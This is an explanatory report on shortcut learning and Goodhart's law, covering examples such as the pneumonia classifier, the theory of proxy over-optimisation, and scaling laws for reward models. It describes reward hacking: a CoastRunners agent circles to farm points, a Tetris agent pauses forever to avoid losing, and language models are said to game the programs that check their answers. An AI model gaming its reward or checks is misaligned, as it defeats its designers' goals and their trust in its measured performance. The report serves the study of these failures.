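# Shortcut learning and Goodhart's law: why training finds wrong solutions

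## What does it mean for training to find a wrong solution?

In machine learning, shortcut learning is a failure in which a trained system does well on its tests by following a rule its designers didn't want, and the problem shows only when conditions change. Goodhart's law is the more general observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once someone optimises it. Together, the two ideas seem to explain why training can produce faulty programs that look right.

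### Training as a search over programs

For most of the history of computing, programmers wrote down what the machine should do. That works for an online shop's checkout, but not for detecting a particular spoken word in a recording, because a microphone delivers about 44,000 numbers a second and nobody can state the rule that turns them into "yes" or "no". Dive into Deep Learning's *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a textbook, describes another approach. Engineers write a flexible program whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. Each setting of the parameters gives a different program, called a model. A second program, the learning algorithm, uses examples to choose the setting.

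To choose, it needs a score. The loss is a number that measures how wrong the model's answers are, so lower is better. For a model f with parameters θ and N labelled examples (xᵢ, yᵢ), the training loss is the average error:

L(θ) = (1/N) Σ ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here ℓ is the error on a single example. Gradient descent, the usual way of lowering the loss in neural networks, calculates how L would change if each parameter moved slightly, then moves every parameter a little in the direction that reduces L. This update replaces θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where η is a small step size. Training repeats it many thousands of times. The update depends on how good the answers are, not on how the model arrives at them.

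"Search" is a slightly loose word for this, since gradient descent doesn't compare candidate programs. But it does end at one program out of a great many, and the same data can lead to very different ones. Zach Furman (2026), in *deep learning as program synthesis*, retells an experiment by Power and colleagues, who trained a small network to add numbers modulo 113 (like adding hours on a clock with 113 of them), using only a fraction of the possible pairs. At first the network got every training pair right and did no better than chance on the rest, as a lookup table would. Much later in the same run it began to get the other pairs right too, and researchers who examined its parameters found a working algorithm based on trigonometry. Both programs fitted the training data about equally well, so a good fit doesn't settle which program the network has learned. Furman also claims that deep learning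 in general searches for simple programs built from parts, but this is a hypothesis.

The training distribution is the source the examples come from, with its particular patterns and frequencies. If nearly all the cows in a photo collection stand on grass, the training distribution includes cows on grass but almost no cows on beaches.

Some tasks don't provide correct answers for a system to copy. In reinforcement learning, the system observes its surroundings, acts, and receives a reward, a number that plays the same role as the loss except that higher is better. Training adjusts the policy, the function from observations to actions. In chess, the reward might be 1 for a win and −1 for a defeat, with no indication of which moves led to the result.

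### What the designers want and what training measures

The true objective is what the designers want the model to do, such as diagnose pneumonia correctly in any patient. This is often hard to write down. Training can only optimise something computable, so designers use a measurable stand-in, the proxy objective, which may be a loss, a reward or a test score. The intended algorithm is the procedure the designers hope training will find, which gives right answers on all the inputs they care about.

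What training optimises can differ from what engineers want in several ways. Lecture slides from Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute call optimisation in machine learning "indirect" because engineers want a good result on one metric, such as accuracy, but optimise another, and because they want good performance on the whole population but have only a sample. A third difference matters more for shortcuts, which is that the population behind the sample may be narrower than the world in which the system has to work.

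Rewards have the same weakness. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes an algorithm that learned to pause Tetris so that it could never lose. Not losing was a reasonable stand-in for playing well until training found a way to avoid losing without playing well.

### Stars and moons

Geirhos and colleagues also give a simple example of a wrong solution. They trained a three-layer, fully connected network (each unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer) to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers removed the link between position and category, its accuracy fell to the level of random guessing, because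 it had learned to use the objects' positions rather than their shapes.

At least three rules can separate the stars from the moons in the training pictures: going by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. People use shape without thinking about it, but nothing in the pictures marks it as the right answer. The researchers concede that the intended solution depends on the observer. A solution is therefore "wrong" relative to what somebody wanted, and the training data may not show what that was.

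To sort out the possibilities they describe four sets of rules, each inside the last. The outermost holds every possible rule, including useless ones such as answering "star" whenever a white pixel appears. Within it lie the rules that fit the training data. Some of these also pass a test on new data of the same kind, and somewhere among those is the intended rule, which keeps working when the data change in a systematic way. A shortcut passes the similar test and fails the changed one. Here is how five rules for the stars and moons would fare:

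| Rule | Training pictures | New pictures, same source | Locations shuffled | Sizes shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Star" if any pixel is white | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| Look up the stored training pictures | works | fails | fails | fails |
| Count white pixels | works | works | works | fails |
| Go by location | works | works | fails | works |
| Go by shape | works | works | works | works |

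Researchers have not agreed on a formal definition of a shortcut, as *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) points out. Some define it by its failure on changed data, others by its fragility under tiny input changes designed to cause errors. The advantage of the nested sets is that one can test for membership.

### Why an ordinary test misses it

The usual safeguard in machine learning is to shuffle the data, train the model on one part, and test it on the rest. Shuffling ensures that both parts come from the same distribution. Statisticians call such a test i.i.d., for "independent and identically distributed".

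This catches overfitting, which is what the second rule in the table does. An overfitted model has learned chance patterns in its sample. A fresh sample doesn't contain those patterns, so the engineers see the score drop. The location rule relies on a regularity that holds throughout the source, so a fresh sample contains it too.

Let P be the training distribution and R(f) be the expected loss of rule f on examples drawn from P. If two rules f and g give the same answer on every input that P can produce, then R(f) = R(g), and even a test set of a billion examples from P won't separate them. More data from P is a good remedy for overfitting, but it doesn't help when a shortcut agrees with the intended rule on every such input.

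An out-of-distribution test, which uses inputs that differ systematically from the training data, can distinguish a shortcut from the intended solution. But it detects only the shortcuts that its changes disrupt. If a test shuffled the sizes of the stars and moons but kept their locations, a model that classified them by location would still get a perfect score. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) concludes more generally that a high out-of-distribution score may be luck, and that the model could still fail on other inputs.

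When several rules achieve the same score on the proxy, the problem is underdetermined. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, tested for this in production-grade systems for vision, medical imaging, language and health records. They retrained each system while changing only arbitrary details, such as the random seed that sets its starting point. The retrained versions did equally well on held-out data but behaved differently from one another on stress tests, which probe properties that the ordinary test ignores. The data had therefore left open which rule training would find. If a flaw in the data had forced one particular bad rule on the system, every version should have shown the same defect.

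Some shortcuts score better than the intended solution on held-out data, instead of tying with it. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish these cases, in which the score improves when the model uses a spurious feature, one that predicts the label in the training data but not in general. Their example is a skin-cancer network that relied on the ink doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The doctors may have known things that the photograph doesn't show, in which case a rule that ignores the ink loses useful information and scores worse.

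### The X-ray classifier that recognised the hospital

The best-documented case of this second sort is a pneumonia detector. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) gathered 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. They measured success by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random scan with pneumonia above a random scan without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. A network trained on scans from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) scored 0.931 on new scans from those two places, but 0.815 on scans from the third system, in Indiana.

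Pneumonia labels were much more common at one training hospital than at the other, appearing on 34.2% of Mount Sinai scans and 1.2% of NIH scans. Ranking every Mount Sinai scan above every NIH scan, without using any information about the lungs, would score 0.861 on the combined test. A separate network identified the hospital correctly for more than 99.9% of scans from each one. It relied partly on the metal tokens that technicians put in the corner of the image, but most regions of a scan were enough to identify the hospital without a token.

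This shows only that the cue was available. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) warns that being able to identify the hospital from a model's internal representation doesn't prove that the model's diagnoses depend on it. Zech and colleagues got better evidence from an experiment. They assembled sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% while varying how the cases were split between the hospitals. With equal rates at both, the network scored 0.739 on the training hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. With rates of 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, it scored 0.899 on the training hospitals and 0.641 in Indiana. Making the hospital more predictive of pneumonia raised the network's score on the training hospitals but lowered it in Indiana.

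Geirhos and colleagues write that the network made its predictions "without learning much about pneumonia at all", which is too harsh. When tested within a single hospital, where knowing the hospital doesn't help, the jointly trained network still scored 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH. In Indiana it did better than networks trained on either hospital alone, which scored 0.756 and 0.725 there, though Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases and the margins of error are wide. The network had learned to detect pneumonia, though not very well, and its score on the held-out test was inflated because it had also learned to identify the hospital.

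Newer and larger models still have the problem. In pathology, researchers now read tissue slides with foundation models, which are big networks trained on broad data for others to adapt. In *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025), De Jong and colleagues examined ten of these models and could predict the medical centre from their representations more accurately than the type of cancer. They traced the classification errors to slides of other classes from the same centre. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that a later study of 20 models by Kömen and colleagues found robustness scores from 0.463 to 0.877, with no model fully robust. The fine-tuning method in *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) raised the score of every model in its trial, towards about 0.9, but its developers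 already knew which spurious feature to train against.

### The explanation in four steps

Put as a chain, the explanation runs as follows.

1. Training optimises a proxy objective, because it has no way to measure the true one.
2. Several different rules satisfy the proxy, and the intended algorithm is at most one of them.
3. Among those rules the learner prefers cheap ones, meaning those that its architecture and training method reach most easily. Simplicity bias, the tendency of neural networks to learn simple functions first, is the usual reason given.
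4. Further optimisation, by more training or by trying more candidates, does not correct the choice and may make it worse.

The middle steps of the chain come from shortcut learning, and the first and last come from Goodhart's law. Each step could be false while the others hold, so this report will test each one separately, and the examples so far already cast some doubt on them. The second step describes the stars and moons well, but in the pneumonia case the proxy rewarded the shortcut as well as permitting it. On the third step, Geirhos and colleagues write that deep networks "always learn the easiest possible solution", yet D'Amour and colleagues could change the shortcut by changing a random seed. Which solution is easiest also depends on the network's architecture. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position in an image, could not have learned the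 location shortcut. On the fourth step, the network that learned to add modulo 113 went from a lookup table to a correct algorithm through further training alone. However, the lookup table was a case of overfitting, which an ordinary held-out test would have exposed. It is harder to say whether longer training can also replace a rule that passes that test.

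## When does optimising a proxy stop serving the goal?

More optimisation improved the network that learned to add modulo 113, but it can also take a system further from what its designers wanted. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known example, in which the company trained an agent, a program that learns by reinforcement, to maximise its score in the video game CoastRunners. Most people take the aim of the game to be finishing a boat race quickly, but it awards points for hitting targets along the route and none for getting round the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but the agent still scored 20% more on average than human players.

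The engineers had assumed that the score would reflect finishing the race. For human players it mostly does, because they hit the targets as they go round the course. DeepMind (2020) describes the targets as a shaping reward, which is given for steps towards a goal so that the agent learns faster. Such rewards can change which behaviour scores highest. "Potential-based" shaping avoids this by giving every position a fixed value and rewarding the agent by the change in value as it moves. Ignoring discounts for delay, a boat that circled back to its starting point would then get no net shaping reward, whereas the CoastRunners targets gave it more points on every lap.

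All proxies are imperfect, but many of them work. We need some theory to tell which imperfections matter, and after how much optimisation.

### From a remark about money to a general law

In 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart wrote about monetary policy that any regularity observed in statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes" (quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*). The popular version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", was written by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in 1997.

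The Arbital article *Goodhart's Curse* gives the example of a rule that banks must hold capital reserves of 3% under some exact definition. Accountants rearrange the balance sheets to meet the definition, which makes the figure a less reliable sign to regulators of whether a bank is sound.

Neither wording implies that the goal gets worse. The banks might be safer than before, but not as safe as their reserves suggest. They might also be no safer, or less safe. People call all three outcomes Goodhart's law, but an engineer deciding whether to keep training needs to know which one to expect.

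### Four ways the link breaks

Manheim and Garrabrant sort Goodhart effects into four categories by mechanism. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) applies these categories to reward models, which are networks that learn from examples to predict which of two answers a person will prefer, so that their scores can stand in for human judgement.

Regressional Goodhart occurs when the proxy is the goal plus some random error. Choosing the highest scores then favours candidates whose errors happened to raise their scores, as well as candidates that are good. For example, a reward model overrates some answers by chance, and those answers are overrepresented at the top of its ranking. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable for any inexact measure.

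Extremal Goodhart arises because very high scores occur in unusual conditions, where the ordinary relationship between proxy and goal may not hold. Suppose that longer answers are always better in a reward model's training data. The model may learn that length is good without limit, and optimisation will then produce answers far longer than anyone wants. This kind of failure can happen because the fitted relationship is too simple, such as a straight line fitted to a curve, or because the relationship itself changes, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds above its design limit. The boat is probably an example of extremal Goodhart, since its score came from a way of playing that people rarely try.

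Causal Goodhart happens when someone raises the proxy in a way that doesn't affect the goal. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so length predicts quality. Padding an answer makes it longer but no more informative. Unlike extremal Goodhart, this failure occurs even when answers are of ordinary length.

Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party with its own aims. The traditional story, possibly untrue, is that British authorities in India paid a bounty for dead cobras and people began breeding them. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) gives a machine learning example in which people spread false cures on social media, where the algorithms often maximise engagement and are easy to fool. Gao and colleagues judged their models too weak to manipulate a reward model on purpose. That assumption is less safe now that language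 models game the programs that check their answers.

### When the error is normal

The regressional case is simple enough to calculate. Let each candidate have a goal value G and a proxy score M = G + E, where the error E is independent of G and both follow a standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1). Nothing distinguishes G from E in this sum, so on average each accounts for half of any score:

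E[G | M = m] = m/2

More generally, the goal's share is Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(E)), and Gao and colleagues prove that the formula is exact for normal errors.

Suppose we select the candidate with the highest M from 1,000. The highest of 1,000 standard normal draws averages 3.24, and M has a standard deviation of √2, so the winning score averages 3.24 × 1.41, or about 4.6. The winner's goal value averages about 2.3. With a million candidates, the averages are 6.9 and 3.4, so the gap between score and goal value widens, but the goal value still rises. Selecting on G directly would give an average goal value of 3.24 from 1,000 candidates, and selecting on M achieves about 70% of that.

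Arbital credits Garrabrant with observing that picking the option with the highest proxy score is still the best strategy in a case like this. The measure has become a target and its scores are too high, but ignoring it or stopping early would not give a better result.

This depends on the error being equally large for every candidate. Arbital gives an example where it isn't. Five actions are worth $10 each, and our estimates of them have a standard deviation of $2. Another five are worth −$20 each, and their estimates have a standard deviation of $100. If we choose the action with the highest estimate, we choose a bad one about nine times in ten. Decision analysts call this the optimiser's curse. Their remedy is to move each estimate towards the typical value, and to move it further where the error is larger. This works only if we know how large the errors are.

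### When the error has a heavy tail

A distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential. If the goal is the same as before, but the chance that the error exceeds x is 1/x³ for any x above 1, then one error in a thousand exceeds 10 and one in a million exceeds 100.

By the usual standards this is the better proxy. The error's variance is 0.75 instead of 1, and the correlation between proxy and goal is 0.76 instead of 0.71. Under mild selection it does slightly better, too. Under strong selection it fails:

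| Candidates kept, by proxy score | Average goal, normal error | Average goal, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0 | 0 |
| Top 10% | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Top 1% | 1.9 | 0.7 |
| Top 0.1% | 2.4 | 0.3 |
| Top one in a million | 3.5 | 0.03 |

Under the heavy-tailed distribution, a better goal value hardly helps a candidate get to the top. To score above 100, a candidate with a goal value of 1 needs an error above 99, which is only 6% more likely than the error above 101 that a candidate with a goal value of −1 needs. With normal errors, a better goal value helps a great deal. To score above 4, a candidate with a goal value of 1 needs an error above 3, which is about 43 times more likely than the error above 4 that a candidate with a goal value of 0 needs.

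Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove the general result in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. Suppose the error is independent of the goal. If the error's tail is heavy enough compared with the goal's, the average goal value of the selected candidates returns to what it was without selection as the threshold rises. If the error's tail is light enough and the goal has no upper limit, that average rises without limit. An earlier essay, *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, recommends not optimising too hard when the error is heavy-tailed, but going "full speed ahead" when it is light-tailed.

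I would not rely on that advice without checking that the error is independent of the goal. Suppose the goal is standard normal, as before, and the proxy has a normal error with standard deviation 2 when the goal lies between −1 and 1, and no error otherwise. The error averages zero and has a light tail at every value of the goal. Yet scores of 5 or more come almost entirely from candidates whose goal value is below 1, because candidates above 1 have no error to raise their scores. However high we set the threshold, the average goal never gets far past 1. If the error had standard deviation 2 and were independent of the goal, the average goal would keep growing with the score, at a fifth of its value.

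### Useless, harmful and benign

El-Mhamdi and Hoang name some of these outcomes. They study how the correlation between measure and goal among only the top-scoring fraction α of candidates changes as α shrinks. They call Goodhart's law weak if the correlation goes to zero, making further optimisation useless, and strong if it turns negative, making further optimisation harmful.

They get the weak form from a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1 with an exponentially distributed error. The goal improves at first and then plateaus. Replacing the exponential error with a power law, like the 1/x³ above, gives the strong form. Candidates with poor goal values need larger errors to pass a high threshold. With a power law, the larger the error a candidate needs, the more its actual error tends to exceed that amount, so among the candidates that pass, the poorest end up with the highest scores.

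Correlation is a slightly odd test, because it also goes to zero, though extremely slowly, when goal and error are both normal, and in that case the goal keeps improving throughout. A 2025 extension of the theory adds a benign form, for cases where optimising the measure still serves the goal, and drops the assumption that goal and error are independent. In its results for light-tailed goal and error, dependence makes no difference, but these results require conditions that rule out examples like the one above. The extension also gives an example with heavy-tailed error, where the heaviness of the tail affects how fast over-optimisation sets in.

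El-Mhamdi and Hoang also suggest a limit on how selective one can safely be. If ρ is the overall correlation between measure and goal, they warn against keeping a smaller fraction of candidates than about √(ρ⁻² − 1). With a correlation of 0.9, we should keep at least the top half or so. With 0.99, we should keep at least the top 14%, and we would need 0.99995 to select only the top 1%. These limits are alarming for anyone who hires people or ranks research papers, but they come from a particular combination of bounded goal and power-law error. My table's heavy-tailed proxy has a correlation of 0.76, for which the formula sets a minimum of 87%, but the goal keeps improving until only roughly the top tenth of candidates remain. When El-Mhamdi and Hoang gave the goal a power law as well, the damage in their example began only at about the top one in four million.

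In their worst case, the expected value of the goal can fall without limit as selection tightens, rather than returning to its average. This can happen if the error has its heaviest tail where the goal is most negative, even though the error averages zero and has the same variance at every value of the goal.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a recommendation algorithm whose suggestions change the user's tastes. The measure understated how strongly the user would come to like what they had already seen. Across 100,000 settings of the algorithm, the measure and the goal had a correlation of 0.8. The setting that scored highest on the measure, with 61,099, scored 986 on the goal, where the best setting scored 56,539. The simulation is a toy, as they concede, but its mechanism is realistic. They tested the algorithm under one set of conditions, and deploying it changed those conditions.

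### How good would a proxy have to be?

A designer might hope for a proxy that no amount of optimisation could turn against the goal. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, worked out what that would require. They use the standard model of reinforcement learning, a Markov decision process. It consists of states, actions that lead from one state to another with fixed probabilities, and a reward for each action in each state. A policy's return J is its total expected reward, with later rewards usually counting for less. Two reward functions are hackable if there are policies π and π′ such that

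J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

In words, switching from π to π′ improves one return and worsens the other. If no such pair exists, the rewards are unhackable.

Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1. A proxy that assigns 1 to the attic, 1 to the bedroom and 0 to the kitchen is unhackable, as long as the robot can only clean a room or leave it uncleaned. Some choices tie on one measure and differ on the other, but the two measures never rank a pair of choices in opposite orders. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, while the owner prefers the reverse.

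The safe proxy is no longer safe if the robot can act at random. Cleaning only the attic, half the time, earns 0.5 under both the proxy and the owner's true reward. Cleaning only the kitchen earns 0 under the proxy and 1 under the true reward. Switching from the second policy to the first therefore raises the proxy return but lowers the true return.

Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same return. A policy's return is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, so each reward function corresponds to a direction in the space of these frequencies. If two rewards have different directions, some small change of policy raises one return and lowers the other. The result also holds for the set of nearly optimal policies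 and the set of nearly deterministic ones, because small changes in every direction are still possible. But for any finite list of policies that don't all behave alike, useful unhackable proxies exist.

They conclude from this that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable and "so cannot be safely optimized". The theorem is sound, but I think the conclusion goes too far. Hackability requires only that one bad pair of policies exists, whether or not training would move from one to the other. It also counts pairs that no one would worry about. A dishwashing robot that solved climate change would earn little dishwashing reward, and that possibility alone makes the reward hackable. Skalse and colleagues themselves say that the definition is arguably too strict and that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking".

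Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan's *Correlated Proxies* (2024) starts from a base policy, such as ordinary human driving, and considers only proxies that correlate with the true reward under that policy. It defines reward hacking as optimising the proxy and getting a policy with less true reward than the base. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls this definition less strict than the one from Skalse and colleagues. It is also closer to what an engineer would worry about. But it misses some losses from continued training. If training doubles the true reward and then loses half the improvement, the result doesn't count as hacking because the final policy still beats the base.

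### Why the true reward rises and then falls

In many reinforcement learning experiments, the true reward rises with the proxy at first, then falls as the proxy keeps rising. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) explains this pattern with geometry.

The environment limits which combinations of action frequencies are possible, and the possible ones form a solid with flat faces. Optimising a proxy means moving through this solid in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. In the interior, this also raises the true reward, as long as the angle between the two rewards is less than 90 degrees. Eventually the path hits a face and must then follow it. The new direction still raises the proxy, but it may lower the true reward.

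A two-dimensional example shows this. Let x and y be how often a policy visits two rewarding states, where neither can be negative and 2x + y can't exceed 4. The true reward is x and the proxy is x + y, so their directions are 45 degrees apart. Starting from zero, the fastest way to raise the proxy is to increase x and y equally. Both rewards rise until the policy reaches the limit at x = y = 1.33, where the true reward is 1.33 and the proxy is 2.67. After that, the proxy can rise only if x falls, because lowering x by one unit lets y rise by two. Optimisation ends at x = 0 and y = 4, where the proxy is 4 and the true reward is back at zero.

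The policy ran out of ways to improve both rewards at once, even though the rewards and the angle between them stayed the same throughout training. I find this the most convincing account of why a proxy can be a good guide early in training and a bad one later, because it doesn't depend on noise or unusual inputs.

Karwowski and colleagues measured how often this happens in small artificial environments (grids, trees and random networks of states). They gave each environment a true reward and a series of proxies increasingly distant from it, then varied how hard they optimised the proxies. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. They call the effect pervasive, but about four cases in five showed no drop. The figure also doesn't carry over directly to real systems, whose designers don't make proxies by mixing in random rewards.

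The geometry can also be used to decide when to stop. Suppose we know that the true reward lies within some angle θ of the proxy, but not where. Karwowski and colleagues track how much proxy reward each step gains per unit of distance moved, and stop when this falls below sin θ times the length of the proxy vector. Beyond that point, further optimisation would lower at least one of the possible true rewards. In the example above, with θ at 45 degrees, the threshold is 1. The first stretch gains 1.41 per unit and the second 0.45, so optimisation stops at the limit, with a true reward of 1.33.

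This prevented a drop in every case tested, but it can also prevent gains. If the true reward in the example had been y instead of x, it would still have been 45 degrees from the proxy, and optimising fully would have raised it from 1.33 to 4. The rule can't distinguish the two cases, so avoiding the loss means giving up the gain. In the experiments, it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. It also requires a trustworthy bound on the angle, which is hard to get if nobody can write down the true reward.

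### Reward models, 2022 to 2026

The best-known measurements come from work on language models. Developers commonly train a reward model on human comparisons of answers, then optimise a language model to score highly on it. Measuring how this affects the true objective would require repeatedly asking people for judgements, which is expensive. Gao and colleagues therefore replaced the people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on its judgements, then optimised against those proxies.

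They did this in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks one. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself. They measured how far each method had moved from the original model with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over the new model's answers, of the logarithm of how much more probable each answer has become. For best-of-n it is log n − (n − 1)/n. Writing d for its square root, they found that the gold score followed

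- R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n
- R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

Both curves rise and then fall, and the best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β). Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000 and found that it still held up to n = 60,000. As the earlier calculation showed, normally distributed error can't produce the fall, so they attributed it mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which optimisation moves the answers outside the range where the reward model is reliable.

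Larger reward models had a smaller β, so they could be optimised further before performance on the true goal declined. Reward models of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Surprisingly, a larger language model didn't over-optimise any more than a smaller one. A penalty for KL divergence, a standard precaution, had the same effect as stopping early, though the researchers warned that this might depend on their settings.

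These were GPT-3-era models. Later work showed that the effect doesn't require a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues' *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train the language model directly on comparisons, using GPT-4's verdicts in place of gold scores. The reinforcement learning formula fitted these results too, with half the error of a quadratic.

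Keeping a model close to the original is also a weaker safeguard than it seems. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the reward has a heavy tail, a model can reach an arbitrarily high average reward with almost no KL divergence from the original, by producing enormously overrated answers on rare occasions. Real reward models seem not to allow this yet. When Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 chatbot answers with an open reward model, Starling 7B-alpha, the scores looked roughly normally distributed, and so light-tailed. They also searched for the highest-scoring strings of text. Using the best of these 1% of the time would have added 13.35 units of divergence and raised the reward by less than 0.03. But a light tail in the reward only suggests a light tail in its error, and they doubt that the error is independent of quality.

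*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) gives the newest result on how far optimisation can usefully go. It models the task as choosing among normally distributed rewards using M comparisons and a KL budget of K, and proves that the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K). Optimising beyond K ≈ log M brings no further gain, because the comparisons don't contain the information needed for it. The paper also repeats the gold-model experiment with a 70-billion-parameter judge and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak gold score followed √(log M) closely, with an R² of 0.97 to 0.99 when the labels were noise-free. For the smallest proxy, plain log M fitted about as well, so the exact formula is not settled.

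Either way, the gain grows slowly with the number of comparisons, M. If it is proportional to √(log M), going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by only about 40%. The experiments used simulated preferences and selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training a new model, so they don't yet show that the law holds for full reinforcement learning on human judgements.

### When optimising a proxy is harmless

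The simplest guarantee needs no assumption about distributions. If the proxy is never wrong by more than δ for any candidate the search could reach, then the candidate with the highest proxy score has a goal value within 2δ of the best available. The best candidate's score is at most δ too low and the winner's is at most δ too high, so if the winner's goal value were more than 2δ below the best, the best candidate would have scored higher. An error that is small everywhere can therefore do only a little harm, however hard we optimise.

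Even when errors can be large, optimisation is harmless if they are independent of the goal and normally distributed, because the goal keeps rising at a fixed fraction of the score. It is also harmless on average if each score equals the expected goal value given everything known about that candidate, because the candidate with the highest score then has the highest expected goal value. Aouad and colleagues use a proxy of this kind in their proofs, and the gain levels off instead of falling. In the geometric setting, optimisation is safe if the true reward lies within a known angle of the proxy and we stop in time.

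All of these conditions concern the candidates that optimisation can reach, but engineers normally check a proxy on the candidates they already have. In CoastRunners, score probably correlated strongly with progress among human players. We can use a pneumonia detector's accuracy at two hospitals to estimate its errors for similar patients and scanners, but not to limit how large its errors could be elsewhere. Whether a proxy's unreliability on some candidates does any damage depends on whether training reaches them, which depends on the learner as much as on the proxy.

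## Why does gradient descent favour the shortcut over the intended rule?

A shortcut and the intended rule often both fit the training data, as location and shape both did in the star-and-moon pictures. The usual explanation for why networks learn the shortcut is simplicity bias, their tendency to learn simple functions. This explains little unless we can tell which rule is simpler before seeing which one the network learns. Several groups have tried to do that, and they disagree about what causes this tendency.

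### Predictivity and availability

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two properties of a feature. Predictivity is how often the feature indicates the right label in the training data, and availability is how easily a network can extract the feature from the input. With plenty of data, a statistician would choose features by predictivity alone.

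The researchers made artificial datasets to vary a feature's availability and reliability independently. Each example had two hidden numbers, a core feature and a shortcut, and the sign of each predicted the label with a chosen reliability. The researchers mixed these two numbers into a list of 100, which was all the network received. They could make the shortcut relatively more available by scaling it up before mixing, or by passing the core feature through layers of random nonlinear transformations. The core feature predicted the label correctly 90% of the time, and the shortcut did so at most that often. Because the two features were correlated, even the best possible classifier used the shortcut a little, so the researchers counted only reliance beyond that as bias.

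When both features were equally predictive, the networks preferred the more available one. When the shortcut was amplified enough, they preferred it even though it was less predictive. Adding layers increased this bias, and networks without nonlinear units showed little of it.

Hermann and colleagues found the same effect in images. They trained ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network, on pictures of a circle and a square whose colours carried the two features. The network relied too much on the larger shape's colour, even when it was the less reliable guide. This may be why networks so often classify photographs by their backgrounds, which usually fill more of the picture than the object does. Waterbirds is a standard test set of water birds and land birds, usually shown against matching backgrounds. The network's accuracy on its mismatched pictures rose when the researchers enlarged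 the bird, removed patches of background or removed the background's colour. Because they changed these properties directly, the experiment is good evidence that a background's size and colour make networks rely on it.

Hermann and colleagues also offer a theorem for very wide two-layer networks of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The network relies more on the feature with the larger a × μ, where a is the feature's amplification and μ is a number that increases with its predictivity. By this formula, a feature that is right 74% of the time beats one that is right 90% of the time once its amplification is more than twice as great. Hermann and colleagues conclude that shortcut bias is inevitable in nonlinear networks. But their proof uses an approximation to the network, and in their measure of sensitivity the preference first appears in the ninth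 derivative, so the theorem gives the direction of the bias but doesn't show that it is large.

### A shortcut that blocks XOR

Availability helps predict which feature a model will rely on, but not how training produces that reliance. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, work through one case in full. Each input is a list of d numbers, each either 1 or −1. The label is the XOR of the first two, which is 1 if they differ and −1 if they match. The third number, the shortcut, agrees with the label on most examples (the majority) and disagrees on a small share λ (the minority). The remaining numbers are random noise.

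They train a two-layer ReLU network by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient at each step from a random batch of examples, called a minibatch. The loss depends on the margin, which is the network's output multiplied by the label. A positive margin means the answer is right, and a larger positive margin means the network is more confident.

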